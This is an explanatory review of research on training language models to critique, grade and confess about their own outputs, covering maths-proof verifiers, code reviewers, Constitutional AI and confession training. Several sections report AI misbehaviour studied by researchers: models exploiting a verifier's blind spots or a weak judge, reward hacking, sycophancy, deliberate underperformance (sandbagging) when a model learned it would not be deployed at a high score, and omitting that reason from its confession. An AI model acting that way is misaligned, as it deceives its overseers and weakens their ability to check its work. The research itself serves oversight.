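For the competitions, the model used a much larger search, and human experts marked its proofs. The generator wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the analyses, giving priority to analyses that reported flaws. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

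When the generator didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. This is the most direct evidence that training made its self-assessments honest, but there were only four such problems across the three competitions.

The IMO result corresponds to 35 points out of 42, which matched Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's scores and was among the best for AI in 2025. The Chinese company RedNote's dots-note-3.0 has since scored 42 at IMO 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

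### Does the generator inherit the verifier's blind spots?

The main worry about this design is that the generator learns from a verifier that makes mistakes. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the generator earns 1.00 for claiming that the proof is correct, but only 0.76 for noticing the flaw and grading the proof 0. The reward meant to encourage honesty then encourages the generator to repeat the verifier's mistake.

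Training can also steer the generator towards proofs that the verifier misjudges. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows this in a toy setting, where a search repeatedly changed programs to raise their score from a learned verifier. With a fixed verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated, with a true score of 0.178. Updating the verifier with real outcomes raised the true score to 0.297, while a fully reliable verifier gave 0.869.

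Shao and colleagues also update their verifier as the generator improves. At first, experts labelled the new proofs, but in the last two rounds of training an automatic process replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks support it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest grade given, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

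This works well for flaws that the verifier catches only occasionally. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if the verifier can never detect the flaw, more analyses don't help, and the proof enters the training data labelled as correct. Retraining could then reinforce this error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

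The best test of this worry is a later system that NVIDIA entered in IMO 2026. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained two versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was trained with reinforcement learning, using DeepSeekMath-V2's reward without the self-assessment part. The other was fine-tuned on 414,890 examples written by a newer DeepSeek model, more than half of them gradings of proofs. Both versions graded proofs during the search, and the system scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff.

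Moshkov and colleagues later checked the graders on 300 proofs from 30 practice problems. A jury of three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, decided which proofs were right.

| Grader | Approvals needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
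| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system used the strictest rule for both trained versions, which accepted very few wrong proofs but rejected most of the right ones. Moshkov and colleagues argue that this is a good trade during a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. The same grader would be much less useful to someone who only wanted to know whether a proof was right. The rates apply only to this set, which has an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs.

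Of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks, the jury gave 23 full marks. It took one point off another for a small formality and gave the last one 0, because its argument relied on an invalid symmetry and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three Nemotron versions had approved both proofs in all 24 of their judgements. Repeated checking therefore couldn't catch the error in the proof that scored 0, but models from other companies could detect it, so using a verifier from a different model family might help.

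Outside models don't catch every grading error, however. At IMO 2026, both the system's own graders and the outside jury overestimated its total by about two points. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. This failure is fairly mild, since the system hadn't fully accepted either proof and submitted them only because it had nothing better.

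Kong and colleagues found that stronger provers weren't reliably better graders. On 31 problems where they tested both skills, models that wrote better proofs rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). On the full set, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Training a generator to prove harder theorems may therefore make it a stricter grader without making it much more accurate.

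### Critiquing every step

DeepSeekMath-V2 judges a proof after writing it. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to comment on each step of a maths solution before writing the next, and to label the step right or wrong. The model learned this format through fine-tuning on critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers and, separately, correct verdicts on those answers. The verdict reward applied only to the critique text, so it did not directly reward the model for writing reasoning steps that were easy to judge.

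The table shows how well the model judged its own final answers, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Right answers upheld | Wrong answers faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The verdict reward doubled the share of wrong answers the model caught, but the share of right answers it accepted fell by about six points. Writing critiques also didn't help it solve problems. It got 48.4% right with them and 48.5% when told to leave them out, so the critiques flagged errors without leading the model to fix them.

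The reward also doesn't depend on whether the critiques of earlier steps are correct. If the last verdict is right, training reinforces all of them, including any that report problems that don't exist. A meta-verifier could address this, though checking every step would take a lot of compute. Xu, Lan and colleagues trained only one small model, with a single random seed.

### Comparing two solutions at a time

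Self-grades do little to help a model choose between solutions if most of the solutions get top marks. In one example from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of its 16 programs for the same problem, then picked one that was too slow. *V1* instead has the model grade two solutions side by side, then ranks all the solutions through a tournament of such comparisons. Without extra training, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests from 66.1%, when it graded each program separately, to 73.3%.

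Singh and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to write programs and to compare them, with each update covering both tasks. They rescaled each grade to a value v between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 if it failed. The model received a reward of 1 − |v − y| for the grade, but only if v was within 0.2 of y.

This cutoff gives middling grades no reward. They added it because the model otherwise gave every program a middling grade, which they call a "safe bet". That name isn't quite accurate because, as with the median, a grade of 0.5 never earns more on average than the better of 0 and 1. A model that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones may gain too little by moving away from the middle.

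A second failure resembles the shortcut in GC-RL. If training included pairs in which both programs were wrong, the model could gradually learn to write empty programs, which are easy to grade. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program. Correct programs then outnumber wrong ones, which encourages generous grades, but that matters less in a tournament, where the aim is to rank the better program higher.

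V1 also provides stronger evidence than GC-RL that learning to judge answers improves the answers themselves, because V1 and the ordinary reinforcement learning it was compared with both used eight model outputs per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning spent all eight on writing programs, while V1 spent four on programs and four on comparisons. V1's first answers were still more accurate, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. When choosing among 16 programs on the older version of LiveCodeBench, V1 reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to grade programs one at a time.

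## OpenAI's critics for human reviewers: finding more flaws or raising fewer false alarms

A summary or an everyday piece of code may have several flaws or none, and often no program can check for them. For such tasks, OpenAI has trained critics that list possible flaws, and a person decides which ones to accept. A longer list tends to contain more of the real flaws, but also more invented ones and more nitpicks (trivial complaints). Here, recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real.

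### Critiques learned from people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. In one example, a model had to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king, who turns out to be a character in the game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should mention the video game.

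People wrote example summaries, critiques and revisions, and judged whether summaries had flaws and whether critiques were helpful. Each model learned all these tasks through supervised fine-tuning, so the critic had the same knowledge as the model that wrote the summary. When asked for a critique, the model had to find fault even with a perfect summary. A separate yes/no judgement gave the probability that the summary had a flaw, which could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique.

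Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, to test whether critiques help reviewers. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the human writer had hidden on purpose, and that writer later judged the reviewers' objections.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
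| Reviewer found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid objections per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. Reviewers made more valid objections and about 70% more invalid ones, while precision hardly changed. Whether the extra valid objections justify the extra invalid ones depends on what happens to the objections afterwards.

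### Why better answers are harder to critique

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the best models'. Among summaries in which people had found a flaw, critics also wrote helpful critiques less often when a better model had written the summary. This fits Li's hypothesis that the errors strong models still make are deeper.

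A more capable model therefore has a harder task when it critiques its own outputs. In these experiments, the model's skill at critiquing grew faster than the difficulty, so helpful self-critiques became more common. The pattern was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect it to hold in general. They also left open whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. A model trained to get high ratings from reviewers could learn to produce flaws that they don't notice. Supervised fine-tuning on human examples mostly avoids this pressure.

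The larger models, unlike the small ones, could also improve their own summaries, but it's less clear that the critiques were responsible. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Do models know of flaws they don't state?

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. To look for such a gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

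- **Generating:** take either answer at random, which gives the model's ordinary quality.
- **Judging:** take the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** have the model critique both answers and a person rate how serious the valid criticisms are, then take the answer with the less serious flaw.

If judging picks better answers than critiquing does, the model may be detecting flaws that it doesn't put into words. Judging did better for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but critiquing did better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same at every model size. Unstated flaws matter for human oversight because a person can check a stated flaw but can do little with an unexplained low score.

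The gap doesn't prove hidden knowledge. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model judging summaries might recognise the style of a particular human writer whose work tends to have flaws, and so choose well without detecting any specific flaw. On the other hand, a person throws out invalid criticisms, which gives the critiquing method some help and would make the gap look smaller than it is.

In a later OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. One possible reason is that a critic works through the code in words, whereas the classifier gives only a probability. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier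 isn't enough to find out what a model knows.

### CriticGPT: learning from inserted bugs

The main subject of that paper is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code. Its critiques quote parts of a program and attach a comment to each. Training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
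2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included a nitpick or a fake problem. They also rated its overall quality.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning with PPO trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

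Inserting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Two contractors comparing critiques of ordinary flawed answers often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

This method makes missed flaws easier to detect than invented ones. A contractor can quickly see whether a critique mentions the inserted bug, but may have to study the code to find out whether another complaint is true. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities. CriticGPT's reward depended on contractors noticing invented flaws, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 later trained a separate model to check for them.

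In one published example, CriticGPT gave both a useful warning and a dubious one. ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked only whether the file's path started with that name, so it would also open files in other folders whose paths started the same way. CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing.

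### The critic, people, and the two together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques of code in which people had already found a natural bug during ChatGPT's training. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors chose between the critiques without knowing their source.

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
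|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone vs people alone | 62.8% |
| People with CriticGPT vs people alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT vs ChatGPT | 62.7% |

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. People working alone made far fewer nitpicks and invented far fewer issues than either model. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false complaints than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Adding a person to CriticGPT therefore improved precision more than recall, but the overall preference for the team over people alone was no greater than the preference for CriticGPT over people alone.

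CriticGPT also found problems outside its main training task. OpenAI had it critique ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the example again with its critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. A second reviewer without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had flagged. About three quarters of its warnings didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

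In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The help CriticGPT did give may also not carry over to larger projects, since most of the programs it was tested on were short.

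### Choosing how many flaws to report

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more precise, but it sometimes reported fewer of the natural bugs than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that can produce longer or shorter critiques without further training. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search, and it works as follows:

1. Make the critic begin by quoting part of the code, then let it write its critique. Do this four times.
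2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make the critic add another quotation and comment to each of these two, producing four new versions of each. Score all eight and keep the best two.
4. Repeat the previous step twice more. Including the first four, this gives 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of quoted passages.

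The number b is a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. The following invented example shows how it affects the choice:

| Critique | Passages | Reward-model score | Total with b = 0 | Total with b = 0.3 | Total with b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.9** | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | **3.6** |

Going from A to B lowers the reward-model score by 0.15 points per extra passage, so B beats A once b is above 0.15. Adding the fifth passage lowers the score by 0.6, perhaps because the comment on it looks like a nitpick, so C beats B only if b is above 0.6. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a comment is true. Only the reward model can favour real flaws over invented ones, and it was trained to predict contractors' preferences.

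McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Higher settings produced more complete critiques but also more false complaints. The researchers used the four-passage setting as the default but didn't know which would be best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

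Every critique in this search starts with a quotation and a comment, so the search can vary the number of complaints but can't return none, even when the program is correct. This matters little in these tests, where nearly all the code has a bug, but it would matter much more if most of the code were fine. Before the search, a model could judge separately whether the code has any flaw, as Saunders and colleagues trained theirs to do.

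### Why OpenAI's code reviewer reports less

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models that also write code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer checks pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can read the whole project and run the code.

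OpenAI traded some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Suppose a project has ten bugs. If a noisy reviewer finds eight of them but developers read only half its comments, about four bugs get fixed. If a quieter reviewer finds six and developers read 90% of its comments, more than five get fixed.

False alarms can take a long time to check. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described comments on her own code that seemed wrong until she investigated for an hour and found that the reviewer was right. Such comments make precision hard to measure, because an outside rater may dismiss them as false alarms.

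Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

pS − V − (1 − p)F,

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the additional harm of a false alarm. The reviewer should make the comment if this is above zero, which means

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does harm worth another 10. The threshold then depends on how much the developer gains from a correct comment:

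| Saving from a correct comment | Report the flaw if the chance that it is real is above |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | Never |

A reviewer following this rule would report a possible serious bug even when the report was probably wrong, but would never mention the trivial one. As with the reward thresholds in GC-RL, the rule works only if the critic can estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right. The rule also treats each comment separately, so F has to include the risk that a developer will ignore the tool in future.

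Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance when an automatic checker supplies rewards for training a model to write code. The checker should catch as many errors as possible, even if it is oversensitive, because no developer has to read its false alarms. It can also use task information that a reviewer of real projects wouldn't have. But a model trained too hard on the checker's rewards could learn to write code in an overly cautious or stylised way. OpenAI therefore trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

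### Reviewing code by the same model

The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots. Trębacz also warns that the generator could learn to write code that gets past the reviewer. OpenAI can't measure this directly, but Trębacz and colleagues compare how well the reviewer does on code written by Codex and on code written by people.

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These rates measure precision only indirectly, because authors may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The gap was wider when the reviewer had less computation for reasoning.

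Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, which seems somewhat generous given that both measures were worse on Codex's code. The difference could come from shared blind spots or from Codex making subtler mistakes, as the better models in the summary experiments seem to have done. The test can't show which explanation is right because its known bugs came from an earlier reviewer's comments, which people then confirmed, so it leaves out any bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed.

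Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found in public data that OpenAI's Codex reviewer left an average of 0.89 comments per pull request on 37,247 pull requests by Codex and 0.91 on 5,485 by other AI products. The reviewer doesn't seem to favor Codex's work by commenting on it less. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and the averages don't show whether the comments were correct or what the reviewer missed.

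People may also trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a review without comments can look like a guarantee of safety, and a reviewer that favours precision will produce more such reviews. They report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but give no figures.

### Adjusting the balance or improving the critic

The simplest way to adjust the code reviewer is to change its instructions. GPT-5 catches more real bugs but raises many false alarms when told to report everything it can find. When told to report only serious issues it is certain about, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real bugs. Teams can set their own rules in a file called AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* still describes this option. A payment system and a personal notebook can then have different standards without separate models. CriticGPT's search offers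 similar control but needs 28 samples and a reward model, whereas an instruction adds almost no computation.

As with the reworded prompts in Zhang's tests, adjustments like these mostly trade one kind of error for the other, but training can reduce both. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and computation. Applying the search to ChatGPT, with CriticGPT's reward model, made ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but they were still less precise than CriticGPT's. Likewise, GPT-5.1-Codex beat GPT-5 on both measures even when GPT-5 had access to the project.

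Training can also create gaps that are hard to fix later. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A higher bonus in the search would make it comment on more passages, but not necessarily on those errors. The right balance also depends on the use, as with GC-RL, so it makes sense to leave the final setting adjustable.

More evidence can also help. GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole project and run code, even before any special training for review. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, describes a security reviewer that also tests suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment where possible. Open-source maintainers had told OpenAI that they already received too many poor reports.

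During the tool's trial, its false-positive rate fell by more than half, and it overstated the severity of flaws over 90% less often. By September, OpenAI had extended it to continuous review of new code on GitHub (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). OpenAI's trial figures don't include how many real vulnerabilities the tool missed. A tool can lower its false-positive rate by testing suspected flaws, which can rule out false alarms without hiding real flaws, but it can also do so by reporting only the flaws that are easiest to confirm.

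## Constitutional AI and confessions: critiques of conduct

An accurate reply can still do harm, for instance by explaining how to break into a neighbour's wifi. A critic of conduct therefore needs a standard other than correctness. Constitutional AI uses a list of written principles, and a newer method called confessions uses the instructions the model received. Without correct answers to compare against, it's harder to tell whether such a critic objects too often or too rarely.

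### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They started from an Anthropic model trained only to be helpful, which would readily assist with harmful requests. The first stage has five steps:

1. The helpful model replies to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. When a user wants to hack a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
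2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random and use its critique request. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. A matching revision request tells the model to rewrite its reply. The new reply advises against hacking.
4. The model critiques and revises the new reply in the same way, until there are four revisions.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains a fresh pretrained model on the prompts and the revised replies.

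The critiques don't enter the training data, so an overstated critique does harm only if it makes the revision worse. The process produced about 731,000 revised replies from 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues also added about 271,000 replies that the helpful model had given to ordinary requests, without critiquing them. These replies are the closest thing in the data to confirming examples, because they teach the new model to answer such requests as the helpful model did.

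In a second stage, a model picks the better of two replies according to a principle, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes using both stages to train its Claude models.

### Can the critique find nothing wrong?

The 16 critique requests differ in how much room they leave for a good reply.

| What the request calls for | Requests |
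|---|---|
| The ways in which the reply is, or may be, harmful or objectionable | 5 |
| The strongest argument for a fault or an improvement | 4 |
| A discussion of whether the reply has a fault | 5 |
| Something in between | 2 |

One of the last two requests tells the model to identify "anything" harmful. The other asks whether the user drew out a harmful reply, but then has the model discuss how the assistant should have responded instead. More than half of the requests therefore push the model to find fault, much like the instruction to find problems that Huang and colleagues tested.

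In Constitutional AI, a revision request follows every critique, even one that finds nothing wrong. Double-Checker, by contrast, returns an answer once the critique ends in "correct".

In a published example about stealing from a grocery store, only the first of four critiques led to a real improvement. The original reply gave practical tips. The first critique objected to them, and the revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The second critique called this reply "perfect", and the next revision hardly changed it. The third critique was that the reply should mention that theft is illegal and strongly discourage it, though it already did both. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the final revision left it out.

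The base rate helps explain this. The first replies were typically harmful, so a critic that always objected would usually be right in the first round. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so later rounds dealt mostly with acceptable replies but drew on the same requests.

A preference model, which predicts people's ratings, gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable when a model stops assisting with theft, so these scores don't show how much of the loss came from needless objections. Running the same critiques on good replies to ordinary requests would have tested over-critiquing better, but the researchers used them only on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

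### Revising with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues read critiques by their 52-billion-parameter model and found some reasonable but many inaccurate or overstated. The model's revisions were still generally less harmful than its original replies.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compares revisions that models of several sizes wrote with and without first critiquing their replies. Critiques made small models' revisions score better for harmlessness, but the difference was barely noticeable for large models. A large model probably needs little more than the revision request, which already tells it to remove harmful content. Saunders and colleagues likewise found that critiques helped little when models revised their own summaries.

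Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms. The transparency argument is weak if the critiques are often inaccurate, because the revision may have fixed something other than the stated fault.

Models trained too much in the second stage overreacted, responding too harshly to harmful prompts or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some of the principles for comparing replies to tell the judge to avoid "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive" ones. None of the 16 critique requests includes a similar warning.

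### Confessions: a separate reward for the self-report

Constitutional AI uses a critique to change the reply. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the reply as it is and trains the model to report what was wrong with it. After the model answers, a system message requests a confession with three parts:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met
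- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can get more by admitting it. DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, adds the grade of a proof and the accuracy of the self-grade into one reward.

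In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making sure the counts were right. Its confession listed the required lengths as an instruction it had failed to follow, and correctly listed describing a new sport as one it had followed.

Even when the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, training one can still affect the other, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training for honesty could in theory make the answers worse. Its method trains an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model answers.

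### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly should usually be easier than fooling the confession judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of getting a trick past the grader, so the trick earns more on average. If denying the trick would also fool the confession judge half the time, admitting it still earns more when the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

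This argument deals with missed admissions, but we can extend it to false ones. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of true admissions, 90% of true denials and 50% of false denials. Let f be the share of false admissions it accepts, and q the chance, as far as the model can tell, that it broke an instruction. Admitting a violation earns 0.9q + f(1 − q) on average, and denying one earns 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q). The model should therefore admit a violation when

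q > (0.9 − f) / (1.3 − f).

If the judge accepts only 10% of false admissions, the model should confess when it is more than 67% likely to have misbehaved. If the judge accepts 70% of them, that threshold falls to 33%, and the model should confess to many things it probably didn't do. The method therefore needs a judge that checks admissions as well as denials.

OpenAI tested the basic argument by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues add that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it hadn't learned to confess to a failure every time. This is a favourable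 case, though, because a wrong word count is easy to confess and fairly easy to check once the confession points it out.

### Missed and false admissions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations unlike those in its training. The tests were designed to provoke the model into scheming, cheating, breaking instructions or hallucinating. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of failing to comply and then not confessing.

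By OpenAI's definition, the 4.4% seems to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. The model would have missed 8.8% of the bad answers if half of all answers were bad, and 22% if only a fifth were. OpenAI gives no such average for false admissions in its announcement, but attributes most errors of either kind to honest confusion.

Barak and colleagues report fuller results from a newer version of the training. Each test targeted one kind of bad behaviour, and another model judged whether the confession admitted it. When the behaviour hadn't occurred, the model mostly denied it or didn't mention it, and training changed this little. When it had occurred, training made the model more likely to list it as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Training therefore seems to have reduced missed admissions without adding many false ones. But the count of false admissions covers only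 the behaviour each test targeted, so false admissions of other faults wouldn't be counted.

On one test the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose (sandbagging). In many of the apparent failures, the confession admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. The omission still matters for oversight, because deliberate failure calls for a different response from ordinary error.

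OpenAI reports that most missed admissions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Separate rewards remove a model's reason to hide a known fault, but they can't make it report one it doesn't recognise. Confessions also cover only what the report format calls for. Barak and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought may reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases.

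Two other studies suggest that models without this training report unreliably on their own conduct. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked about four traits that nobody had trained it to have. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may be true, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do.

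*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models understated their harmful behaviour when they predicted how they would act from an abstract description of a situation. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Asking about AI assistants in general, rather than about the model itself, removed most of the understatement. A confession is an easier task because the model can see the answer it gave.

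### Does a model's critic share its faults?

A model that sees nothing wrong with flattery may approve a flattering reply, and training on its own judgements could then make the habit stronger. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with models that they had deliberately given a fault. The experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tuning gives a model one of four faults.
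2. The model produces new training examples from its own outputs.
3. Fine-tuning on those examples gives the final model, and the researchers compare how often the fault appears before and after.

Two of the seven methods tested involve self-assessment. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, reviews it and writes an improved version, which becomes the training example. In self-rewarding, the model scores its answer from 0 to 5, and the training example consists of the score followed by the answer. This version of self-rewarding keeps low-scoring answers too, rather than selecting only those the model scores highly.

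The faults were sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer), reward hacking, emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on risky financial advice) and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. To produce sycophancy, Africa and Mani trained models on about 20 maths examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. Where this worked, the models accepted an average of 77.6% of wrong answers. This is an extreme case of what can happen when the training data has only confirming critiques.

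The table shows average changes in percentage points for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Plain self-training, which Africa and Mani ran on four of the five models, uses the model's first answer without review.

| Fault | Rate before | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | +6.0 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −1.5 | −7.1 |
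| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Misleading pattern | 40.3% | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |

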